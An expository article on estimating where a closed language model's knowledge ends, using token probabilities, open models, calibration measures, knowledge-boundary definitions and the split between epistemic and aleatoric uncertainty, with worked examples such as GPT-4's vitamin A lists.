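# Detecting where a closed language model's knowledge runs out with the help of an open model

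## What a closed model hides and what token probabilities show

A large language model writes text one word or word piece at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every word or piece that could come next, given the text so far, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. These probabilities give some evidence about which parts of an answer the model has good grounds for. Most users of commercial models never see them, because the provider runs the model on its own machines and sends back text, often with no probabilities and sometimes with a few. Such a model is called closed, or black-box. Anyone can download an open model's weights (the numbers set during training), run the model, and read its probabilities. Researchers have tried using open models to find out where a closed model's knowledge runs out.

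When a user asks a closed model for fifty animals unique to Australia, it returns fifty entries. The koala appears early and is correct. Around the fortieth entry, the model lists the short-beaked echidna, which also lives in New Guinea, and perhaps a lizard that no zoologist has described. It presents all fifty in the same tone, so only a specialist, who would not need the list, would catch the errors.

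### From raw scores to the probability of an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are whole words when the word is common and fragments when it is rare. The vocabulary is large: Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open model of 2025, has 131,072 tokens. At every step the model gives each token in the vocabulary a raw score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

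p(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Suppose the text so far is "One animal unique to Australia is the" and, for simplicity, only three tokens can come next: "koala" with a logit of 2, "qu" with a logit of 1 and "numbat" with a logit of 0. The exponentials of these logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and their sum is 11.11. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives "koala" a probability of 0.665, "qu" 0.245 and "numbat" 0.090.

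Suppose the software picks "qu". The model then computes new probabilities for the next token and gives "ok" 0.90 (the rest goes mostly to "oll", since "quoll" starts the same way). After "quok" it gives "ka" 0.99. The probability of the whole answer "quokka" is the product of the three probabilities, 0.245 × 0.90 × 0.99, or about 0.22. Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023) give the general formula in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models*, which is the product of each token's probability given the question and all the tokens before it. Programs usually add logarithms instead of multiplying, which is why providers speak of log probabilities or "logprobs". Here the three logarithms are −1.41, −0.11 and −0.01, so nearly all of the doubt comes from the first token.

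An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it depends on the answer's length as well as on what the model has learned. Ten tokens at 0.9 each multiply to 0.35, so a long species name can score lower than a one-token answer at 0.5, even though each of its tokens was more probable. Geng and colleagues report that researchers commonly correct for this by normalising for length, or use the average or lowest token probability instead. For "quokka", which has three tokens, the length-normalised value is the cube root of 0.22, or 0.60.

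The other is temperature, a setting that divides every logit before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "koala" in the example rises from 0.665 to 0.867. But OpenAI's service and common software for running open models typically report log probabilities from the undivided logits, whatever temperature the user chose for picking tokens, according to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo, 2025).

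### Three levels of access

How much of this a user can see depends on the provider, and the levels differ more than they might seem to.

At the lowest level of access, the user gets only text. They can ask the same question many times and check whether the answers agree, which is expensive, or ask the model to state its confidence, which gives coarse results. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) asked GPT-4 to give each of its answers a confidence score between 0 and 1. It gave exactly 0.9 on half of the questions, so the scores can't be used to rank those answers against each other.

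At the middle level, the provider also returns the log probability of each token it sent and of a few of the likeliest alternatives, with a maximum of twenty at OpenAI in 2025. The probability is usually concentrated in the top few tokens, even when there are 131,072 to choose from. Moslonka and colleagues generated 180,000 tokens with Mistral-Small and measured how much probability fell outside the ten likeliest tokens at each step. The median was below one part in ten thousand. A short list is therefore usually enough to measure how spread out the model's choice was. It is less useful for finding answers that the model could give but seldom does, because the provider returns no probability for a species whose first token ranks three-hundredth. The median is also a poor guide to the minority of steps where the probability is spread thinly, which are the steps of most interest here.

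The highest level of access is to the full weights, which only open models provide. The user can read the probability of every token at every step and compute the probability of any text, including an answer that another model wrote. The user can also read the internal vectors that produce the logits, and change the logits before the software picks a token.

### What providers return in late 2026

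When Shrivastava and colleagues wrote in November 2023, neither GPT-4 nor Anthropic's Claude-v1.3 gave users its token probabilities. Access has since widened and then narrowed again. Among recent OpenAI and Google models with a documented or stated policy on access to probabilities, the strongest return only text.

Whether OpenAI provides log probabilities now depends on reasoning, the working that many newer models write before their answer. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, on 3 September 2026, its *Changelog* listed log probabilities among the features that Astra does not support. Under OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, developers working with any model in the family must remove requests for log probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no such setting, so developers cannot get log probabilities from them. GPT-6.1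 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have it, which implies that they return log probabilities with reasoning switched off, though the guide does not say so explicitly.

A model that returns token probabilities may not return as many as a user requests. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user compared several models in the spring of 2026. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the chosen token, but requests for two or more alternatives caused a server error. A later post reported that GPT-5.4 had started to handle requests for twenty alternatives, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

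Google opened access and withdrew most of it in about a year:

- In July 2025 Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log probabilities for Google's Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform for developers.
- In December 2025 Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* still described an option to get between 1 and 20 top candidates per token. The July 2026 version of Google Cloud's guide has no such section.
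- Users in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that their requests to Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked until that day, then failed with a message that the model did not support the feature.
- When J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked on Google's forum whether this was a bug, the reply was that log probabilities "are no longer returned for 3.X models" and that this was intended.

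That reply is a forum post, not a published policy, and it does not cover Gemini 4 Argon, which came out in October 2026. J_Kvt found that the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned the numbers. But on 18 September 2026 Google limited the 2.5 models to customers who had already used them. *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, from the tracking site Releasebot, lists 2 November as their deprecation date and 1 December as the date from which requests to 2.5 Pro go to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

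A user would also learn less from the log probabilities of a reasoning model's final text alone than from those of a model that answers directly. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer is the numbat", the token "numbat" in the final answer will have a probability close to 1, however doubtful the reasoning was.

### What a good confidence score has to do

A confidence score can be good in two different senses, and a method can succeed at one while it fails at the other.

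A score is well calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are right. For example, about 70 per cent of the answers scored 0.7 should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error. The researcher sorts answers into bins by score, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. A perfect result is zero. Geng and colleagues warn that the result depends on how wide the bins are.

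AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores order the answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3, there are six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

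A model can be perfectly calibrated and still fail to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If it gets 70 per cent of questions right and attaches 0.7 to every answer, its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie. Shrivastava and colleagues point out this degenerate case and therefore judge methods mainly by how well they separate right from wrong. Conversely, halving every score in the five-answer example changes the calibration but leaves the AUROC at 0.83. Someone deciding which ten of fifty animals to look up needs the ordering, while estimating how many of the fifty answers are wrong requires calibration.

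Shrivastava and colleagues report a measure called AUC, which differs from AUROC despite the similar name. They let the model skip the questions on which its confidence score is lowest, record its accuracy on the rest at every possible cut-off, and average the results. Random scores give an AUC equal to the model's plain accuracy, not 0.5 as with AUROC. GPT-4 answered 73.5 per cent of their questions correctly, so the AUC of 80.5 per cent from its stated confidence is 7 points higher than random scores would give. The AUROC of the same scores was 0.65.

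### Why token probability is a useful sign, and where it misleads

The first and longest stage of training teaches a language model to assign high probability to the token that comes next in a vast body of text. The probability tends to concentrate on one continuation when many texts agree on a fact, and to spread across several when texts are few or contradict each other. This doesn't guarantee that a probable continuation is true, but it is a reason to expect that low probability and error will often occur together.

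In tests by Shrivastava and colleagues, token probabilities were on average a better guide to whether a model's answer was correct than the confidence it stated in words. The tests used twelve sets of multiple-choice questions, on subjects from medicine and law to common sense. For Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, the probability of the chosen option had an average AUROC of 0.74, against 0.55 for stated confidence. For text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model that did return probabilities, the figures were 0.72 and 0.50. Results varied widely between subjects. Llama 2's probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.87 on business ethics but only 0.55 on abstract algebra, hardly better than guessing.

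Multiple choice also avoids the method's first weakness, its sensitivity to wording, because each option has one fixed form. In free text, the same answer can be worded in several ways, which splits its probability. A model may give 0.12 to "thorny devil", 0.08 to "thorny dragon" and 0.05 to "moloch", which are three names for one lizard, so the probability of any single name is less than half the lizard's total of 0.25. Geng and colleagues describe a solution by Kuhn and colleagues, who sample several answers, group those that mean the same, and add up the probabilities within each group. Grouping does not help with list questions, where several different answers are correct. Koala, quokka and numbat are all correct and split the probability at the first token, so the 0.22 for "quokka" in the earlier example does not mean a 78 per cent chance of error.

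The second weakness comes from later training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on human judgements of its answers to make it a helpful assistant. This rewards answers that people like, so it can change token probabilities for reasons that have little to do with how well the original text supported a fact. Shrivastava and colleagues cite work suggesting that such training harms calibration. In their own comparison, the base version of Llama 2 70B separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than the chat version, so in that case at least, later training mostly preserved the ranking of answers by probability. But one pair of models from 2023 is weak evidence about current systems, which go through much heavier later training.

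Moslonka and colleagues note that models also produce wrong answers with high certainty, and no cut-off on a score based on token probabilities will catch those errors.

A user who gets only text has to find even this imperfect signal elsewhere, and an open model can supply it in two ways. First, it can provide a confidence score for each answer the closed model gave. Shrivastava and colleagues did this indirectly by asking GPT-4 and Llama 2 the same question, keeping GPT-4's answer, and using Llama 2's confidence in its own answer as the score. Second, the open model can generate answers the closed model did not give. The researcher steers the open model away from the fifty animals already on the list, collects what it produces instead, and checks whether the closed model can tell the real ones from the false.

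## What counts as the edge of a model's knowledge

An open model can score a closed model's answers or look for ones it missed. Either way, the aim is to find where the closed model's knowledge ends, which researchers call its knowledge boundary. They disagree about whether this boundary separates questions, facts or single answers, and about what a model must do to show that it knows something. A small example from the central study in this field shows how much the choice of definition matters.

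### GPT-4 and the raspberries

In *Perception of Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models through Semi-open-ended Question Answering*, Wen, Tian and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for foods rich in vitamin A but low in fat. The list began with carrots and spinach, but entry 46, raspberries, was wrong. They then asked GPT-4 which vitamins raspberries are rich in. It named C, K, E and the B group, and added that raspberries "also contain small amounts of vitamin A". So GPT-4 answered the second question correctly but had contradicted that answer in its list.

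By contrast, GPT-4 left plantains off its list. The open model LLaMA-2-13B included them, which was correct according to a check of online sources. When asked directly about plantains, GPT-4 replied that they contain vitamin A, "but not in very high amounts". Wen and colleagues count this reply as misinformation, which seems harsh because the question sets no threshold for "rich". The raspberry case is clearer, since hardly anyone would call a food rich in a vitamin if it contained only small amounts.

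### Sorting questions into answerable and unanswerable

Most studies define the boundary by separating the questions a model can answer from those it can't. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) places a question inside the boundary if the model answers it correctly under greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. The paper calls this a heuristic, because another way of picking tokens might produce a better answer, and applies it only to questions with clear-cut answers. *Towards Fully Exploiting LLM Internal States to Enhance Knowledge Boundary Perception* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) counts a question as known if the correct answer appears anywhere in the response. *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (Wang and Lu, 2026) defines the boundary by generating questions that a model can confidently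 answer and questions that it cannot.

Where the edge of a model's knowledge falls depends heavily on how the researcher asks. Ni and colleagues tested the open model Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions, a collection drawn from Google searches. With the same weights and questions, the model got 27.5 per cent right when it answered directly and 44.4 per cent when the prompt told it to reason first.

A rival definition uses a success rate instead of a yes-or-no verdict. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) place the boundary at the prompts that a model gets right about half the time across randomly sampled answers. This accounts for the way models often answer the same question differently on different tries, but it still assigns one number to a whole prompt.

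In the raspberry example, a split by question places each question inside or outside the boundary, but doesn't settle whether the model's knowledge of raspberries is inside it. The direct question is inside. The request for a list is inside if one correct entry is enough, because carrots are correct, and outside if every entry has to be right.

### Definitions that allow for wording

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, draw the boundary between facts and take into account the many ways of asking about each one. They choose a threshold, written ε, above 0.5 and at most 1, and look at the probability that the model gives to the correct answer under each wording:

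- The model has prompt-agnostic knowledge of a fact if the probability exceeds ε for every wording.
- The fact is unanswerable if the probability is below ε for every wording.
- Anything in between is prompt-sensitive knowledge.

A fact is inside the boundary if at least one wording of the prompt gets the model to answer correctly. Nobody can try every wording, so Yin and colleagues search for the best one. Their program adjusts the prompt step by step to make the correct answer more probable, and penalizes departures from the original meaning. On PARAREL, a set of facts with several hand-written wordings each, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 gave the right answer for 34.4 per cent of facts with one wording picked at random, 54.8 per cent when success with any of the hand-written wordings counted, and 71.4 per cent with the prompts found by the search.

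A search aimed at the correct answer could put that answer into the prompt. To check for this, Yin and colleagues ran the same search on false facts, where success would mean that the prompt had led the model to the answer. The search succeeded for 3.4 per cent of them, compared with 3.3 per cent when they tried all the written wordings, so leakage explains little of the gain. But the search needs the model's weights, so with a closed model a researcher can only try paraphrases by hand.

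*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, describes three nested boundaries. The innermost, called the outward boundary, contains the facts that a model gets right under every tested wording. The parametric boundary contains the facts that at least one possible wording can elicit from the model. The universal boundary contains everything that humans know and can express as a question with an answer. Facts between the outward and parametric boundaries are prompt-sensitive, those between the parametric and universal boundaries are unknown to that model, and anything beyond the universal boundary is unknown to everyone.

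Suppose ε is 0.6 and the model gives the correct answer with probability 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 under three wordings of a question. The fact is inside the parametric boundary and outside the outward one. A tester who tried only the first two wordings would put it inside both. One success places a fact inside the parametric boundary, even if the model guessed, but a tester can't prove that a fact is outside it however many wordings fail, because the next one might work.

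Both definitions work for questions with one correct answer but not for questions with several. The probabilities of different answers to the same question cannot add up to more than 1, so at most one answer can exceed a threshold above 0.5. In the earlier example, a threshold of 0.6 would put "koala", at 0.665, inside the boundary and "quokka", at 0.22, outside it, although both are correct. A researcher can avoid this by asking about each animal separately, but that is already a step towards a boundary between answers.

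### Facts a model holds but rarely gives

A third approach tests whether the model can rank right answers above wrong ones, regardless of what it would write. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) collect plausible right and wrong answers to a question and pair each right answer with each wrong one. The model's knowledge, K, is the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. This is close to AUROC applied to the answers to one question, except that ties count as misses.

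The result depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the token probabilities the model assigns to the answer, or to "True" when it is asked whether the answer is correct. Internal scores use the vectors inside the model. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge when an internal score ranks answers better than every external score does.

They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and had another language model mark each answer right or wrong. To get the internal score, they trained a linear classifier on other questions to predict from the model's vectors whether an answer was right.

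One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its code with a BMW engine. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and ranked three of the eight pairs correctly. When Gemma judged each candidate as true or false, its probabilities for "True" ranked five pairs correctly. The classifier ranked all eight correctly, although "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 samples.

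On average across models, the internal score measured 40 per cent more knowledge, in relative terms, than the best external one. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama. On 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9 per cent of all questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it.

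Some of this may not be the model's own knowledge, because a classifier trained on labelled answers could learn general signs of a plausible answer. Gekhman and colleagues reply, fairly, that ranking many candidates for the same question is a much stricter test than telling true statements from false ones in general, but this doesn't fully remove the doubt. They also left out larger models because of the cost. Nobody outside the provider can run the classifier on a closed model.

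Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, avoid this last problem by testing storage through behaviour alone. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the page's text up to the point where the fact appears. They counted the fact as encoded, meaning stored, if the model could either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact at that point, and did so correctly in more than half of its gradable responses. The test for counting a fact as known was harder, because the model had to answer four questions without the surrounding text and get each right more than half the time. Two of the questions followed the direction of the original sentence and two reversed it.

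The best models in the test, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent without reasoning. Letting models reason before answering recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but could not give directly. The recall failures are partly due to the strict standard, under which a fact counts as not known if the model fails even one of four questions. Even so, when a recent frontier model gets a Wikipedia fact wrong, it is more likely to have failed to retrieve the fact than never to have stored it. This may be less true of other material, because developers are especially likely to train on Wikipedia.

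### Why list questions need a boundary between answers

A list question has many correct answers and an objective test for each one. Wen and colleagues call such questions semi-open-ended. They had GPT-4 write questions that each ask for a list of things meeting several conditions. They asked for questions whose answers stay the same over time and ruled out vague conditions such as "popular" or "important", but "rich in vitamin A", which is also vague, still appeared.

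Wen and colleagues reject the split by question because a list question is partly answerable. Some of its correct answers are easy and others are obscure, and the model may handle the two very differently. There are three ways to force a verdict on the whole question, and all of them fail:

- If one correct entry is enough, almost every list question is answerable, including the one that produced the raspberries.
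- If one bad entry is too many, most are unanswerable. GPT-4 gave at least one incorrect or unverifiable entry on 82.9 per cent of the 953 questions.
- If the list has to be complete, hardly anything passes. Wen and colleagues suggest that there may be hundreds of correct answers to a question about Australian animals.

Someone who asked for fifty animals could not use any of these verdicts to decide whether to trust a single answer, such as "echidna". Wen and colleagues therefore draw the boundary between individual answers to the same question. An answer is beyond the boundary if it is correct but the model is unlikely to give it, or if it is wrong and misleads the model. They sort these answers into four categories by comparing GPT-4's own judgment of each one with a web check.

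In their scheme, an answer is safely inside the boundary only if GPT-4 lists it, the web check confirms it, and GPT-4 also judges it correct when asked. A correct answer that GPT-4 did not list therefore counts as beyond the boundary, even if GPT-4 confirms it when asked about it.

The survey mentions these list questions alongside unclear and controversial questions in its discussion of knowledge that no human has. They don't fit well there, because anyone can look up the answers, such as how much vitamin A a raspberry contains.

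The table sets the definitions side by side, treating the request for a list as one more way of asking about raspberries.

| Whose definition | What puts something inside the boundary | Verdict on the raspberries |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The model's greedy answer to the question is correct | Direct question inside; list question depends on how strictly one marks the list |
| Wang and colleagues | A success rate above about one half on the prompt | Needs repeated samples |
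| Yin and colleagues | At least one wording works | Inside, prompt-sensitive |
| *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* | Outward: every tested wording works. Parametric: at least one does | Outside the outward boundary, inside the parametric one |
| Calderon and colleagues | Every question about the fact works | Not known, though probably stored |
| Gekhman and colleagues | No single line; K runs from 0 to 1 | Needs scores for each food, which GPT-4 does not provide |
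| Wen and colleagues | GPT-4 lists the answer, it is correct, and GPT-4 agrees | Outside |

That shared assumption matters because Yin and colleagues require all wordings to have the same meaning, and a request for a list of foods is not a paraphrase of a question about raspberries. A strict reading of that requirement excludes the list request, so GPT-4 counts as knowing the fact. GPT-4's single reply to each question is also weak evidence when the definitions depend on probabilities.

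So it would be misleading to say that GPT-4 does not know how much vitamin A raspberries contain. It had the fact but failed to apply it while writing a long list. The entry is still wrong, and a boundary between answers is the only one in the table that identifies it.

### Four failures that look alike in a list

The phrase "doesn't know" can refer to at least four different failures in a model, and a list of what the model doesn't know is rarely enough to tell which one occurred.

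A model may answer wrongly because it never stored the fact. In Calderon and colleagues' test on Wikipedia facts, this explained few of the errors made by the best recent models and more of those made by smaller ones. The usual remedy is a larger model or more training data.

A model may also store a fact but fail to produce it, as Gemma did with "Volvo Buses". A different wording, some reasoning or a direct question might help here, but more data would not obviously do so.

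A model can produce a correct answer and then fail to recognise it as true. Wen and colleagues found that GPT-4 rejected some correct answers from the later entries in its own lists. A system that asks a model to check its own list would delete these correct answers.

Finally, a model can be confidently wrong. GPT-4 left Malabo, in Equatorial Guinea, off a list of capitals with more than two official languages, though the web check had marked it as a correct entry. When asked how many official languages Malabo has, GPT-4 answered without hedging that it has two, Spanish and Pidgin English. This error probably caused the omission, and repeating the question would be unlikely to help.

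These failures can overlap. Gemma was confidently wrong about the Volvo B58, giving "BMW" a probability of 0.761, but its internal vectors still separated the right answers from the wrong ones. Low confidence doesn't prove ignorance either. Ni and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly, using the model's internal vectors before it had written anything. On Natural Questions, the classifier wrongly predicted success on 8 per cent of the questions and wrongly predicted failure on 18 per cent.

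### Does leaving an answer out show that the model does not know it?

There are good reasons to doubt that a missing answer shows that a closed model lacks the knowledge, and searching for answers it missed is less informative if it doesn't.

Many omissions occur simply because the model's list is short. GPT-4 gave 52 answers per question on average, over three rounds of asking. If a question has 300 correct answers, a list of 52 leaves out at least 248 of them, however many the model knows.

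The deeper objection comes from psychology, which has long distinguished recall from recognition. Someone who cannot think of a name may still pick it out of a list. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) looked for the same gap in language models. They trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested throughout whether each model could state a fact and judge a proposed answer. The models learned to judge answers before they could state the facts themselves. When they were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to state the old ones collapsed, while their ability to judge answers about them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

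Davidson and colleagues found a similar order in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, using stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither state nor recognise facts with little coverage on the web. They could recognise facts with more coverage, and could both recognise and state those with more still. The less familiar answers to a list question may well fall in the middle range, where a model leaves out an animal that it would accept if someone named it. Calderon and colleagues similarly report that models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, but no worse when they could choose from several options.

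There is also evidence from inside the models. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) found that when a model is asked for a list, such as the cities of a country, it first raises the scores of all the answers and then suppresses the ones already given. If so, an answer can be active inside the model at every step and still never rank first.

Counting omissions is still a reasonable way to measure how useful a list is to its reader. If the numbat is missing, a reader who has only the list doesn't learn of it, whether GPT-4 never stored it or stored it and didn't retrieve it. The reader also can't ask about an animal they have never heard of.

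But the reply supports only the claim about the service, not the claim about knowledge. An omission and a gap in knowledge also need different remedies. If GPT-4 would recognise the numbat, an open model need only suggest the name and GPT-4 can confirm it. If it would not, someone has to consult another source. A study that counts every omission as ignorance will therefore overstate the gaps in the closed model's knowledge. Asking the model about each missing answer separately would show by how much.

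A weakness of recognition tests is that a model may say yes too readily. Yin and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 to judge statements as true or false in several wordings. It accepted 44 per cent of the true statements from PARAREL in at least one wording, and 36 per cent of a set of false ones. Davidson and colleagues found that models that had learned a new answer to replace an old one often accepted both.

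So a test of recognition has to include wrong answers as well as right ones. Davidson and colleagues weight the two by how often a user would propose a wrong answer, a share they call α, and subtract what a model could score by always giving the same verdict:

score = (1 − α) × share of right answers accepted + α × share of wrong answers rejected − the larger of α and 1 − α

Suppose a model accepts 95 per cent of right answers and rejects 40 per cent of wrong ones. If half of the proposed answers are wrong, it scores 0.475 + 0.20 − 0.50 = 0.175. If only one in ten is wrong, it scores 0.855 + 0.04 − 0.90 = −0.005, slightly worse than accepting every answer. The choice of wrong answers matters as much as their proportion. Rejecting "banana" as the capital of France takes far less knowledge than rejecting "London", and a model that rejects an invented lizard may still accept the echidna.

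## Finding the low-confidence part of an answer

Drawing the boundary between individual answers requires a way to tell which ones the model is unsure of. Wen and colleagues could not read GPT-4's token probabilities, so they treated the last quarter of its list as the low-confidence part.

### How GPT-4 wrote the lists

GPT-4 wrote both the questions and the answers. It first proposed areas of knowledge, and the finished data contain 953 questions across 32 of them, from geology to games. For each area, the researchers posed as a professor setting a test, showed GPT-4 two sample questions and offered it a $100 tip. Every question had to begin "Tell me a list of" and avoid specific numbers. One question is about female writers of the Victorian era whose work focuses on social reform. Another, about world capitals with more than two official languages, is in the data despite the ban on numbers.

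Wen and colleagues asked GPT-4 each question three times. In the second and third rounds, they showed it everything it had listed so far and asked for more. They then merged the entries into a single list per question, with an average of 52 entries. They call the first 75 per cent of each list "common-sense answers" and the rest "ambiguous answers". There are 13 ambiguous answers per question on average, or roughly 12,400 in total.

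This label is based only on an entry's position, not on its probability. Wen and colleagues justify it by comparison with people, who tend to start with the answers they are surest of. The comparison has some merit, since a model that mostly picks probable tokens will tend to list the koala before the numbat. But an entry's position also depends on which of the three rounds produced it. If the rounds are about equally long, the last quarter comes entirely from the third, after two requests for more. Those requests may have led the model to add weak entries when it would otherwise have stopped. On about 7 per cent of the questions, GPT-4 did reply that it had already listed everything it could.

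### Testing the position rule

The lists that Wen and colleagues print in full don't fit the rule well. GPT-4 gave 67 entries when asked for the capitals. London came first, but it does not have three official languages. Montreal, Johannesburg and Biel/Bienne came second, sixth and eighth, but none of them is a national capital. The rule counts all four as common-sense answers. Port Vila is the capital of Vanuatu, which has three official languages, but the rule marks it as low-confidence because it comes 59th.

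GPT-4 may have been confident about London and wrong, which would be consistent with a rule about confidence. But starting from the end of this list would have been a poor way to choose which entries to look up.

The list of foods rich in vitamin A has other problems. Wen and colleagues present raspberries as an example of an ambiguous answer, but raspberries are entry 46 of 78, well inside the first three-quarters of the list. They appear again as "Raspberry" at entry 74, one of seven repeats among the twenty or so entries in the last quarter. Cantaloupe is at both 10 and 62, so unless the researchers removed repeats before dividing the list, it counts as both a common-sense answer and an ambiguous one.

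In a third list, of lighthouses on Atlantic islands, entries 48 to 55 are all in Scotland. Listing one Scottish lighthouse probably made GPT-4 more likely to list another, so an entry's position partly depends on what GPT-4 had just written.

Three lists chosen to illustrate particular answers are a small and unrepresentative sample. A fair test would compare error rates across all 953 questions, but Wen and colleagues report an error rate only for the last quarter, about 40 per cent. Readers cannot tell whether that is worse than the first three-quarters without a figure for those too.

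Evidence from other kinds of text is mixed on whether later statements are less accurate. *From Single to Multi* (2024) examined bullet-point summaries of multiple documents and found that earlier points were more often accurate than later ones. The pattern reversed within the top three positions because models tended to open with broad, less accurate remarks. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) cites earlier work in which errors increased towards the end of a text, but found no systematic increase in its own data. Neither study used list questions, and both measured accuracy, not confidence. They give some reason to expect later entries to be worse, but they don't support the specific cutoff of 75 per cent.

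### Why a low probability need not mean ignorance

Access to GPT-4's real probabilities would not have solved the problem, because the correct answers to a list question share the probability between them. A model that knows five correct answers equally well can give each a probability of 0.2, while one that knows 300 equally well can give each no more than 0.0033. The second model's answers therefore look less certain, even though it knows far more.

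A language model can be unsure of the next word because it lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) or because several continuations are acceptable (aleatoric uncertainty). Learning more reduces only the first kind. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin et al., 2024) illustrates the difference with Sweden's largest lake. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", there is essentially one right continuation, so any uncertainty is epistemic. After "Vänern is", a writer could continue in many ways, so some of the uncertainty is aleatoric.

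The usual measure of how widely a model spreads its probability is entropy. For each possible continuation, one multiplies the probability by its base-2 logarithm, then adds up the results and reverses the sign:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Suppose we ask a model what year a small museum opened, and it gives four years a probability of 0.25 each. The entropy is 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits. If we ask for an animal unique to Australia and it gives the koala, quokka, numbat and bilby 0.25 each, the entropy is again 2 bits. After training on the museum's records, the model gives the right year 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, and the entropy falls to 0.24 bits. Training on books about marsupials doesn't lower the entropy for the second question in this way. If the model learns four more animals and spreads its probability evenly over all eight, the entropy rises to 3 bits.

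The two kinds of uncertainty can also occur together. If the short-beaked echidna replaced the bilby among the four animals, the entropy would still be 2 bits, but a quarter of the probability would be on a wrong answer. This is usually what happens near the end of a long list, and entropy alone doesn't reveal it.

### Using a larger model to separate the two

Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. They ran a small and a large open model on the same text and picked out the tokens where the small model's entropy was high, for instance between 2 and 3 bits. If the large model's entropy was close to zero, they labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic, because a model with more knowledge could predict the token with near certainty. If the large model's entropy was in the same range as the small one's, they took the uncertainty to be aleatoric.

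They then trained a linear classifier to predict this label from the small model's internal vectors alone. The text came from Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, so the large model could not have memorised them. They also balanced the two labels and matched the preceding token across them, because any model's predictions are uncertain after a full stop.

The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.93 with LLaMA 7B as the small model and LLaMA 65B as the large one. The best cut-off on the small model's own entropy was hardly better than guessing, at 0.54. The classifier was trained only on Wikipedia text, but it scored 0.79 on computer code, 0.81 on proceedings of the European Parliament and 0.88 on posts from question-and-answer sites. With the Pythia models, which are smaller, it scored 0.86 on Wikipedia and between 0.68 and 0.80 on the other kinds of text.

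These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ahdritz and colleagues left out tokens where the large model's entropy was neither near zero nor as high as the small model's. When they put those back and divided the tokens at an entropy of 1 bit, accuracy for the 7B and 65B pair fell from the high 80s to about 75 per cent, which is still well above the baselines.

Another test needs no classifier. It adds one of the small model's most likely next tokens to the end of a copy of the text, puts that copy before the original text, and runs the model again. If the model lacks a fact, it should repeat the added token, but if it is uncertain because several continuations are good, its predictions should not change. This worked moderately well on LLaMA 7B, with an AUROC of about 0.7 against about 0.55 for entropy alone. On Pythia, the AUROC was 0.53 to 0.54, no better than entropy.

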